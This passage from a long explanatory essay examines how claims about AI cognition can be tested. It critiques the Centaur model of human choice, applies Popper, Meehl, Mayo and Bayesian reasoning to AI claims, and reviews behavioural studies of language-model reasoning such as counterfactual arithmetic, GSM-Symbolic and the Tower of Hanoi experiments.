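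They also object that the original participants often saw pictures and had to respond quickly, while Centaur reads a description. Giving people the text version would be easy, but nobody has done it, so we don't know whether they would make the same choices from text.

### Does Centaur need to know the task?

Suppose a participant presses the same key as last time on 80% of trials. A program that knows only this habit will have an average penalty of

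−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50,

compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. It can do this without knowing whether the experiment is about trees or rockets.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns of this kind in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat specialised models even without a task description, but on other tasks it did worse than those models when the record of earlier choices was missing.

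Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a stricter version on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They tried three changes:

- They removed the instructions but kept the account of each trial. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output "J" every time. Centaur went on predicting human choices and again beat the specialised models on all four.
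- They removed everything except the sequence of keys pressed. Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The test that removed the instructions is weak evidence for this, because a reader could work out much of the tree-planting task from the trials. The test that told Centaur to output "J" is not much stronger, because Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the record showed that they were not pressing J every time. A psychologist asked to predict the next key would also have ignored the instruction.

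Centaur's results when given only the sequence of keys are much better evidence. No one could reconstruct the task from that sequence, yet Centaur still beat the specialised models twice. So beating those models doesn't show that Centaur has captured how people think about the task. Centaur does use the context, though, since it predicted significantly better with the original text than in any of the three altered conditions.

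The habits are also a real part of human behaviour, and some specialised models of the two-step task already include a term for people's tendency to repeat their choices. A fairer comparison would add such a term to every specialised model and then measure how much of Centaur's lead remained.

Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that Liu and Ding had not refuted the broader research programme but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". The Centaur researchers had not answered Live Science's questions when it published the article.

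### The LAPITHS analysis

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, rated Centaur's plausibility as a model of the human mind on the two-step task. Centaur scored 0.96 for matching human performance, 0.37 for generality, and 0.17 for having the mechanisms that theories of human learning require. The mechanism score makes up half of the overall score, which is 0.42 out of 1.

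The total of 0.42 depends heavily on the scoring rules. Centaur got no credit for planning because its design has no explicit step that combines the chance of reaching each planet with the value of being there. But training could have produced such a step inside the network, and only examining the network's internals could rule that out. The total therefore mostly measures how far Centaur's visible design differs from one family of theories.

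Da Pelo and colleagues also gave five ordinary language models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, a file about the task's rewards and compared their answers with 300 human decisions. The models, which had not been trained on Psych-101, had penalties of 0.54 to 0.58, compared with Centaur's 0.51 on the magic-carpet version. This suggests that a model can come close to Centaur on this task without learning from millions of human choices.

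However, Centaur's probabilities came directly from the network, whereas Da Pelo and colleagues estimated theirs by asking each model the same question 150 times and counting the answers. They used a setting that should make a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the variation they counted may not reflect the model's real uncertainty. When they removed the reward information for the current trial, two of the models scored 0.67 and 0.69, about as badly as a coin toss, so the good fit depended largely on having that information in the file.

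### The case for a good predictor

The Centaur preprint anticipated a hostile reception and cited an old worry that established researchers would attack any unified model like "killer bees". But its best argument for Centaur doesn't require the model to be a theory.

If a theory's average penalty is 0.56 per choice and Centaur's is 0.44 on the same choices, at least 0.12 of the theory's penalty comes from predictable patterns that the theory doesn't account for. This is true however Centaur works. Without such a comparison, a psychologist can't tell whether a theory's errors come from a flaw in the theory or from randomness that nobody could predict.

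Binz and colleagues used this idea to look for a better theory of how people choose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They first prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. On a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so that lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

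The team then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product that had fewer good ratings but was approved by a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a blend of counting good ratings and following the best expert. Counting gives each expert a weight of 1, following the best expert gives weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and a number σ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture. The blend has a readable formula and scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

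Suppose the best expert likes product A and the two least reliable experts like product B. At σ = 0.8, A scores 1 and B scores 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, so the model favours A. At σ = 0.3, A still scores 1 but B scores 1.51, so the model favours B.

This is a real use for Centaur, and it worked with fewer than a hundred participants. But the team improved the formula by studying the same choices they later used to score it, so the formula still needs to be tested on new people.

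They also concluded that people combine two rules of thumb instead of adding up the ratings with a weight for each expert. Centaur helped the team find a better equation, but the equation can't support this conclusion, because a blend of two sets of weights is just another set of weights, here 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. Under this model, someone who mixes two rules of thumb would make the same choices as someone who trusts the experts to different degrees.

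### What prediction alone establishes

Accurate prediction on new people shows that their behaviour is partly regular and that the model's input contains enough information to exploit that regularity. A theory that predicts much worse is missing something, though it may be only a simple habit, such as pressing the same key repeatedly. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist, therefore went too far when she told The New York Times (2025) that prediction "in this context is a red herring".

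Predicting behaviour doesn't establish which procedure produced it, just as you can't tell from a machine's correct sums whether it carries digits or counts. A program might learn to predict which questions GPT-6 Astra will get wrong without reasoning anything like Astra. Similarly, Centaur's success at predicting people is not evidence that Llama, or language models in general, think like people.

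Researchers can learn about the procedure by changing conditions that affect one procedure and not another. Da Pelo and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on model-based planning in the two-step task when their working memory is overloaded, which makes sense if planning uses a limited memory. Centaur has no comparable limit, but it could have learned from text how people behave under such a load. Researchers could describe the extra load to Centaur and see whether its predictions shift as people's choices do. They could then give Centaur itself more to keep track of, without describing any extra load on the participant. If its planning weakened only in the first case, Centaur would have learned how the limit affects people without having that limit itself.

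## What makes a claim testable

Overloading either Centaur or the participant it imitates would be a useful experiment, because two explanations of Centaur's success lead us to expect different results. Most public claims about AI come without such an experiment. Someone who says that AGI will be built some day, or that language models only imitate reasoning, has not told us what we would observe if they were wrong.

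### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory must rule something out. He compared Einstein's physics with the psychoanalysis of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied a different shift in starlight passing the sun than Newton's did. Arthur Eddington measured the shift during an eclipse in 1919, and the result could have contradicted Einstein's theory.

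Popper thought psychoanalysis ran no risk of being refuted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of two men: one pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other dives in to save it. A psychoanalyst could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, and could have explained them equally well if they had swapped roles. Popper did not think this made psychoanalysis meaningless. He also thought an untestable theory could become scientific once someone worked out how to test it, as later astronomers did for Copernicus's theory.

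His criterion depends on a logical asymmetry. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. Conversely, a single unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but failing to find one never refutes the claim, because there is always somewhere else to look.

"AGI will be built some day" has the same form as the claim about unicorns. If nobody has built an AGI by 2100, one could still be built in 2101. "No machine will ever be an AGI" has the same form as the claim about swans, so one machine would refute it, provided the speaker has said what counts as an AGI. By contrast, "by the end of 2030, an AI system will score at least 90% on this test" can be refuted, and so can its denial.

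Popper used hafnium, the element with atomic number 72, to show how an existence claim can be made testable. Chemists who knew only that it should exist searched for it without success. They found it after Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties.

Popper also insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). But he knew that refutation is less certain in practice than in logic. A black swan that seems to refute "all swans are white" might be a white swan covered in oil. He compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which follows agreed rules and can later be overturned.

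### Which assumption failed?

A theory rarely implies a prediction by itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine both emphasised this, and philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem. The psychologist Paul Meehl wrote it as a formula. In a slightly simplified form, Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, gives the structure of a test as

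T · A₁ · A₂ · Cₚ · Cₙ → (if O₁, then O₂).

*T* is the theory, and the dots mean "and". *A₁* and *A₂* are auxiliary assumptions, such as the assumption that a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to. *Cₚ* is the clause "other things being equal", *Cₙ* is the claim that the experimenters set up the conditions they report, and *O₁* and *O₂* are observations. If *O₁* occurs and *O₂* does not, at least one item on the left is false, but we cannot deduce which.

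A prediction can fail even when the theory behind it is right, because the test also depends on other assumptions. Meehl imagines testing a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. To make students anxious, the experimenter tells them that they failed an exam. Each student then makes up stories about pictures, and the experimenter scores the stories for a wish for company. A top student might not believe the grade and get angry instead of anxious, a weak student might be used to failing, and the stories might be a poor measure of the wish for company. If a test needs four independent assumptions and each has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all four are true is 0.41.

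Tests of language models have the same structure. If a model has memorised templates (solution patterns for familiar kinds of problem), we expect it to do worse on new problems, but only if those problems are missing from its training text and are no easier than the old ones, and the scoring program works.

If your child's temperature reads 40°C, you can blame the thermometer. You can logically go on blaming thermometers after four others show the same reading, but it stops being reasonable. Evidence can likewise give good reason to choose one theory over another even when logic doesn't force the choice. Some philosophers went further and concluded that evidence can never settle such a choice, a doctrine that Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, calls ill argued. Popper similarly thought that repeated tests usually reveal the source of the error.

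### Good rescues and endless retreats

In the early nineteenth century astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to require. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. From this they calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Later, some tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. There was no Vulcan, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit.

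Both rescues, including the one that failed, were legitimate by Popper's standard because astronomers knew from each where to point a telescope. He contrasted them with Marxists' response when capitalism did not collapse. Marxists could blame counter-revolutionaries, but they did not specify which actions had saved capitalism or what would happen next.

Popper's student and critic Imre Lakatos wanted to judge a whole series of such responses. In his essay on research programmes, published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), a programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters will not give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Meehl's *Appraising and Amending Theories* describes several ways of defending the core, including rejecting the observation, doubting the instrument and denying that other things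 were equal. Lakatos allowed these defences as long as the changes led to new predictions and some of them succeeded. He called a programme progressive if it met this condition and degenerating if its supporters only explained away the latest failure.

Suppose a sceptic holds that language models retrieve stored solutions, and then a model passes a difficult exam. The sceptic replies that the exam had leaked into the training text. This is a good reply because it predicts that the model will fail an exam written next month. When the model passes that one too, the sceptic says that the new questions resembled old ones, and after the next success, that exams never required reasoning anyway. By this point the sceptic is only revising the theory to accommodate each new result.

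An enthusiast can retreat in the same way by blaming one failure on the prompt and another on the harness, and by saying after a third that the next model will succeed. Any of these excuses may be true. A researcher can check by changing the prompt or the harness and running the test again.

Lakatos's leniency makes it hard to decide when to give up a theory. As Rubin (2025) points out, Lakatos conceded that no result can logically refute a causal theory. He also set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, so reasonable people can disagree about whether a sceptic or an enthusiast should have given theirs up by now.

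### Weak predictions and severe tests

Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, complained that theories in areas such as personality and social psychology are neither refuted nor confirmed, but "merely fade away" as people lose interest. He blamed this partly on loose links between theory and prediction. Researchers often derive predictions through steps that seem obvious but rest on unstated assumptions, so if a prediction fails, nobody feels obliged to give up the theory.

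The predictions were also too easy to confirm. Many psychologists predict only that one group will score higher than another, which becomes easier to confirm as experiments get more precise. Physicists predict a specific number, so greater precision makes their predictions harder to confirm.

Suppose a theory predicts only that a model will do worse on reworded problems, and the model answers about 80% of problems correctly. With 200 problems of each kind, the gap has to be about 8 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual level, but with 100,000 of each kind, 0.35 points is enough. Rewording almost always makes *some* difference, so a huge test will nearly always detect one, and about half the time it will be in the predicted direction even if the theory is worthless. A theory that predicted a drop of 10 to 12 points would be much easier to prove wrong.

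According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Suppose a developer claims that its model almost never makes a mistake in multiplication. A model that fails on 10% of problems would still get five out of five right 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but it would get 50 out of 50 right only 0.5% of the time. A perfect score on 50 problems is therefore strong evidence against an error rate of 10%, but weak evidence against an error rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would get a perfect score 61% of the time.

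This calculation assumes that someone chose the problems before seeing the model's answers. If the developer ran 500 problems and published 50 that the model got right, the perfect score was guaranteed and provides no evidence.

### Weighing two hypotheses

Popper's logic applies best to predictions that must come true if the theory is true. Claims about language models mostly make an outcome more or less probable. For these, we can use Bayes' rule in the form

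P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

*H₁* and *H₂* are rival hypotheses, and *E* is the evidence. The first term in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted *E*. We multiply our earlier odds by this ratio.

Suppose a model has either memorised templates or uses a general procedure, and we test it on problems of an unfamiliar kind. Suppose also that its accuracy will drop with probability 0.8 if it has memorised templates, and with probability 0.1 if it uses a general procedure. A drop then favours memorised templates by 8 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should now put the probability of memorised templates at 8/9, or about 89%.

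But the new problems might also be harder. In that case almost any model would do worse, so suppose the probabilities of a drop become 0.95 and 0.9. If there is an even chance that the problems are harder, the probability of a drop is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.875

for memorised templates, and

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

for a general procedure. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.75, and someone who started with even odds should now put memorised templates at only 64%.

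| Chance that the new problems are harder | If accuracy drops | If accuracy does not drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 to 1 for templates | 4.5 to 1 for a general procedure |
| 1 in 10 | 4.5 to 1 for templates | 4.4 to 1 for a general procedure |
| 1 in 2 | 1.75 to 1 for templates | 4 to 1 for a general procedure |

If there is even a one-in-ten chance that the new problems are harder than the old ones, a drop in a model's accuracy loses nearly half its strength as evidence. The same doubt hardly weakens the evidence from a model that keeps its accuracy, since doing well on problems that may be harder is still impressive. Critics who rely on failures therefore have more reason to check the difficulty of their problems than enthusiasts who rely on successes. Enthusiasts have to check a different assumption, that the problems were really new.

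Researchers can use the same arithmetic to divide the blame for a failed prediction among the assumptions behind it. With even odds on the two hypotheses, a drop raises the chance that the problems were harder from 50% to 67%. A researcher could then give both sets of problems to people. If people find them equally hard, most of the original 8 to 1 ratio is restored, although problems that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models.

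These probabilities are judgements, and a defender of general procedures might say that such a model would slip on new problems 40% of the time. The ratio would then be only 2 to 1, even if the problems were equally hard. Writing the numbers down doesn't settle this disagreement, but it shows both sides what they disagree about. A likelihood ratio also compares only the hypotheses someone has thought of. The hypothesis that a model uses a general procedure for some problems and templates for others might predict the result better than either.

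### The theory crisis in psychology

Psychologists have long tested claims without strong theories. In the 2010s they discovered that many published findings could not be reproduced when other people repeated the experiments. The first remedies were mostly statistical. In 2019 Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky argued that weak links between theories and predictions were also to blame.

The idea that abstract concepts have their roots in bodily sensations led to an experiment in which people who had briefly held a hot cup of coffee rated a stranger as "warmer". Later studies failed to replicate the result, but this was only weak evidence against the idea, because it had never specified which sensations affect which judgements.

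In Oberauer and Lewandowsky's illustration, any particular effect of this kind has a 10% chance of being real if the theory is true and a 2% chance if it is false. Discovering the effect favours the theory by 5 to 1, but establishing its absence counts against the theory by only 0.98 to 0.90, or about 1.1 to 1. They contrast this with a theory that strictly implies an effect, where the effect has a 20% chance of being real if the theory is false. Discovering that effect also favours the theory by 5 to 1, but establishing its absence refutes the theory.

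The loose theory also produces more false discoveries. If researchers test 100 of its possible effects, and the theory has an even chance of being true, about six of the effects will be real. Ordinary statistical methods will detect five of those and give about five false alarms, so half the discoveries will be wrong, compared with about 4% for the strict theory.

Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, attribute the crisis partly to psychology's subject matter. They discuss ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that someone who has just resisted a plate of cookies will give up sooner on a puzzle. Hundreds of studies seemed to support it. Then many laboratories jointly repeated an ego depletion experiment and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

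Psychological theories are hard to test for three reasons. First, psychologists have too few solid findings that a theory must fit, whereas Copernicus had to account for centuries of planetary observations. Second, they seldom check that a test measures what it should. For example, researchers used a task of crossing out letters to wear down self-control, and a later study found no sign that it did so. Third, they can't easily change one thing in a mind at a time. If people give up on a puzzle sooner after resisting cookies, the cause could be worn-down self-control, but it could also be anger or lower motivation.

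Oberauer and Lewandowsky recommend turning theories into computer models so that their predictions can be calculated. Eronen and Bringmann doubt that this will help much, because equations about self-control are of little use if nobody knows how to measure self-control. A formal model would stop a theorist from changing the prediction after seeing the results, but it can't fix a bad measure.

Research on machine reasoning faces all three obstacles. "Reasoning", like "self-control", has no agreed definition, and rewording a problem can change its length, familiarity and difficulty at once. But researchers who have a copy of a model have a big advantage over psychologists, because they can run it a thousand times from exactly the same starting point, while a person who has solved a puzzle once is no longer the same test subject.

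### Are claims of machine reasoning refutable?

Elchanan Mossel, a mathematician at MIT, argues that current claims of machine reasoning do not meet Popper's standard. *The Refutability Gap* (January 2026) made this argument, and a revised version, *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (June 2026), extended it. Mossel is mainly concerned with reports that a language model has discovered something new in science or mathematics. The model may instead have repeated a result from its training text without credit.

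He lists four faults. Outsiders can't search the training data for an earlier version of the discovery, which might be in another language or phrased differently. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may not be able to repeat the experiment. Reports generally omit the transcript, which would show how much the scientists contributed through their prompts. They also leave out failed attempts and any estimate of what the same people could have achieved without AI.

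These are serious faults, but most of them don't make a claim logically irrefutable. "No earlier document contains this proof" has the same form as "all swans are white", and anyone who finds an earlier proof refutes it. Closed training data makes the claim harder to *test severely*, because critics can't search the place where an earlier proof is most likely to be. Mossel's requirement that other people be able to repeat an experiment is better supported, since Popper also required that different observers be able to check the observations used in a test.

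The faults also affect some claims more than others. When OpenAI announced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, it claimed that the proof was correct and new, and that a model had produced it. Mathematicians can check whether the proof is correct without knowing anything about the model, but they would need the transcripts to judge how much of it was the model's own work.

Missing transcripts are the easiest problem to fix. A company can publish them, and Mossel notes that researchers can run their own experiments and keep the records. Some models carry summaries from one conversation to the next, so he asks for the transcript of every conversation that contributed to the result.

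Model updates are also a manageable problem. Researchers can download an open model and keep it unchanged, and some companies offer dated versions of their closed models. Mossel's statement that there are currently no safeguards against updates is therefore too strong. But a company can withdraw a dated version, and nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on a model that was never released.

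To avoid leaving failures unreported, independent researchers can publish a list of problems in advance and then report every result. Outsiders can't make a company do this for its internal work, though an auditor with access to the logs could count the attempts. To estimate what people would have done without AI, someone would have to randomly assign similar research teams to work with or without a model, which would be expensive but possible.

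The training data is the hardest part, and Mossel suggests it may also be the most important. He names IBM's Granite models as an exception because their data, training method and weights are all public. However, a result about Granite may not hold for a stronger model. A company could allow an independent group to search its data privately. Mossel also suggests comparing how well models answer questions about older and newly derived knowledge. A model that relies on retrieval should do worse on the newer material, but so would any model if the newer questions were harder. The same problem reduced the earlier figure of 8 to 1 to 1.75 to 1.

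For some tasks, researchers can be almost certain that a problem is new without seeing the training data. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ways to choose two 20-digit numbers, so any training text can contain only a tiny fraction of the sums. If a model reliably adds pairs chosen at random, it is not recalling memorized answers. It may still have learned the method from a textbook, as people do.

Mossel proposes that an output is evidence of retrieval if the training data contains a near-duplicate, and of reasoning if it doesn't. But a model could reason its way to an answer that is also in its training data, just as a student can work out a theorem that is already in the library. A near-duplicate makes retrieval plausible but doesn't show that it happened. Even with fully open training data, we would still need experiments where retrieval and reasoning predict different results.

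### Five requirements

Popper, Meehl and Mayo disagree about a good deal, but a claim about AI that meets these five requirements would satisfy most of what they ask for:

1. **Defined terms.** The claim states what would count as "reasoning", "AGI" or any other disputed word.
2. **A named system and conditions.** It specifies the version of the model, the harness, the tools and the number of attempts.
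3. **A differential prediction.** It identifies an outcome that is likely if the claim is true and unlikely if a named rival is true.
4. **A failure condition stated in advance.** It specifies the result that would count against it before anyone has seen the data.
5. **Checked auxiliary assumptions.** Someone has tested the other things that the prediction depends on, such as whether the problems are new and equally hard.

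Oberauer and Lewandowsky object to the fourth requirement because they think the date of a prediction matters less than how strictly the theory implies it. Suppose a researcher notices in old data that people tend to confuse words they saw close together in a list, and only later learns that an existing theory of memory implies exactly this. The finding supports the theory, even though nobody announced the prediction beforehand. That seems right, but only if the theory is strict enough to determine the prediction. Claims about machine reasoning seldom have such a theory behind them, so a dated statement is often the only protection against adjusting the prediction to fit the result.

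*Line Goes Up* (2025) argues that reasoning models, which are language models trained heavily on step-by-step problems, appear to be "matching and mimicking reasoning steps" from their training text and combining them by complicated learned rules. We can't tell from this claim which problems such a model should fail. If the model can combine the steps in any order and number, it can solve any problem those steps can solve, which we would also expect of a general procedure. The claim would be testable if it included a limit, for example that accuracy will collapse on problems that combine familiar steps in an order the training text never used.

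Brockman's "I do think we're there" does not meet the first requirement. He could fix this, possibly without a theory of mind, by naming a list of computer-based jobs, saying how well and how cheaply Astra should do them without supervision, and stating the score at which he would withdraw the claim. People who define AGI differently could still reject the list, but they would know which jobs and standards they were rejecting.

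One small claim that can meet all five requirements today is that a particular model has a general method of addition and not just a store of remembered sums. "General method" means that the model can reliably add numbers whose sum it can't have stored. We give one dated version of the model, with no calculator or programming tools, 100 random pairs of 20-digit numbers to add, with one attempt at each. A model that only remembers sums should get almost none right, while a model with a general method should get almost all of them right. We announce beforehand that any score below 90 counts against the claim. Then we check that the test setup contains no calculator and that the scoring program accepts answers with commas. We also check that the model can copy a 20-digit number without dropping a digit, since a model that misreads the question could fail for reasons unrelated to addition.

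This test does not require a complete theory of cognition, just as psychologists did not need one to establish that people come to prefer things they have seen before. Eronen and Bringmann give that finding as an example of a useful result that has no accepted explanation. But a score of 98 on this test would not show whether the same model can plan a journey.

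## Behavioural tests of how language models reason

A model that reliably adds random 20-digit numbers has a general method for that one task, but claims that language models "reason" or "only match patterns" cover many tasks. Researchers have tested such claims by changing one aspect of a problem and checking whether the model still solves it.

A simple goal can produce a complicated system, so training a language model to predict the next token doesn't rule out that it thinks. The popular argument that a model can't think because it is "just a next-token predictor" therefore doesn't make these experiments unnecessary. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) compares this argument with calling people "just next-child producers" because evolution favoured whatever left the most descendants. The comparison doesn't show that language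 models think, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. But anyone who uses the argument still has to name the ability that models lack and say how we would notice its absence.

### Three explanations for a correct answer

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. The first program scores higher but fails on any question outside its table.

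There are at least three rival explanations for how a language model correctly answers a problem such as "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 30. How many are left?"

- **Recall.** The model has stored this problem, or a near copy, along with its answer of 66.
- **Local heuristics.** The model has learned cues that usually go with the right operation, such as multiplying after "trays of" and subtracting after "left".
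- **A reusable procedure.** The model works out how the quantities are related and calculates from that, whatever the quantities are.

These explanations predict different results when the problem changes:

| Change | Recall | Local heuristics | Reusable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Worse if the text no longer resembles the stored copy | Worse if the cue words change | Little change |
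| New numbers | Gives the old answer | Little change | Little change, apart from slips on longer numbers |
| More steps | Fails beyond the stored lengths | Fails when the cues conflict | Declines as slips accumulate |
| Unfamiliar kind of problem | Fails | Fails unless old cues happen to work | Works if the model already has the necessary steps |
| New rules | Gives the answer under the old rules | Mixes old and new rules | Works if the model can swap one rule for another |

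Changing the numbers in a problem can reveal when a model has recalled its answer. It is a poor way to tell whether the model uses heuristics or a procedure, and changing the rules works better for that. A model may also recall one answer and calculate the next, so a result applies only to the model and kind of problem tested.

### Unfamiliar rules and improbable answers

For the 2023 paper *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on familiar tasks and altered versions of them. One altered task was addition in base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine. The sum 35 + 48 is 83 in ordinary arithmetic but 84 in base 9, because 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over, so you write 4 and carry 1.

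The models usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did much worse on them than on the familiar ones. Models relying on recall alone should not have beaten chance, and models using a fully general procedure should not have lost so much accuracy. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied substantially on procedures tied to the usual conditions.

They also checked whether the models understood the new rules, for example by asking them to count in the new base. This was sensible, but understanding a rule doesn't make it easy to use. People who grew up with base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, even if they understood the rules.

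In a 2024 follow-up to their cipher experiment with GPT-4, McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length. Its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable texts to 92% on the most probable. Both figures were much higher than GPT-4's 13% and 51%, but accuracy still depended on how probable the text was.

The cipher's rule is the same whatever the hidden text, so a model that applied it perfectly would decode familiar and unfamiliar phrases equally well. A model that applied the rule but sometimes slipped towards familiar phrases would be more accurate on those phrases. The follow-up is therefore evidence against flawless decoding, but it doesn't show that o1-preview lacked a method. Both models are now old, and the size of this gap needs to be measured again in 2026 models.

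### Names, numbers and distractions

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school word problems. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of these problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell on the new versions across the 25 models they tested, and they took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

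Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They used a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range of numbers did not increase significantly. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

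They then asked the eight models to answer in other formats, including as a short Python program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The failures turned out to have different causes:

- Phi-2 still did worse on the new versions when it answered in words, but not when it wrote programs, so its weakness was probably in calculating.
- Gemma-2b improved when it had to list the known quantities under a heading first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what.
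- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B did worse only with the original format, and number size did not account for it. Długosz and colleagues could find no better explanation than patterns learned from the training text.

This analysis counts against the blanket claim that language models can't reason, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that some models depend on familiar wording. The results for the other 12 models weren't significant, but those models may still have been affected. If a model gets 80% of the 100 original problems right, its score has a standard error of four percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a small drop. None of the 20 models has more than 30 billion weights, and none is recent.

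Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops, of up to 65%, when they added an irrelevant remark to a problem. In the baker's case, the remark might be that five of the rolls are slightly darker than the rest. A model that takes any number as a cue to calculate will subtract five. Better models now largely avoid this failure. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) adds distractions to the same 100 problems, and only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapses.

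*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) turns AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, into a harder test. It changes the text of each problem in 13 ways but keeps the mathematics and the answer. For example, it swaps words for their opposites, reverses the letters of every word, or writes the problem in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explains how to undo nearly all of these changes.

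Altering the text of the problems reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. All eight models handled swapped words fairly well. The weaker ones failed mainly when the change split words into separate characters, probably because this breaks up the usual tokens. Even Gemini's score on one set of problems fell from 99% when the text snaked across the grid in rows to 65% when it snaked in columns.

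Sensitivity to wording is therefore no longer a weakness of language models in general, since GPT-5.4 hardly has it. But Golikov and colleagues' test can't rule out that a model unscrambled a problem, recognised it and remembered the answer, because the problems come from 2024 and 2025 and their answers stayed the same. The researchers also cut off each response at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, so the open-weight models may have failed some problems only because they reached that limit.

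### The Tower of Hanoi and the collapse of accuracy

In the best-known experiment on length, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models on steadily larger versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

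Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 31 moves. With eight disks, which take at least 255 moves, its accuracy was close to zero. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also collapsed as the puzzles grew. Near the point of collapse, the models started writing less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

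Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models might have reached their token limit or stopped because the list of moves was getting too long. But at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapses well before that. Shojaee and colleagues also checked every move. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 50, so the models were making errors rather than cutting the list short.

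Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen acknowledges that the sample was small. The models may also have recalled the program, because textbooks have used the Tower of Hanoi to teach recursive programming for decades.

Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was decisive. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues set puzzles with six or more pairs and counted the models' answers as failures.

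This objection doesn't cover every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong as early as move 4 on the three-pair puzzle, which has an 11-move solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with the three-pair puzzle and also got 100 pairs across in a boat for four.

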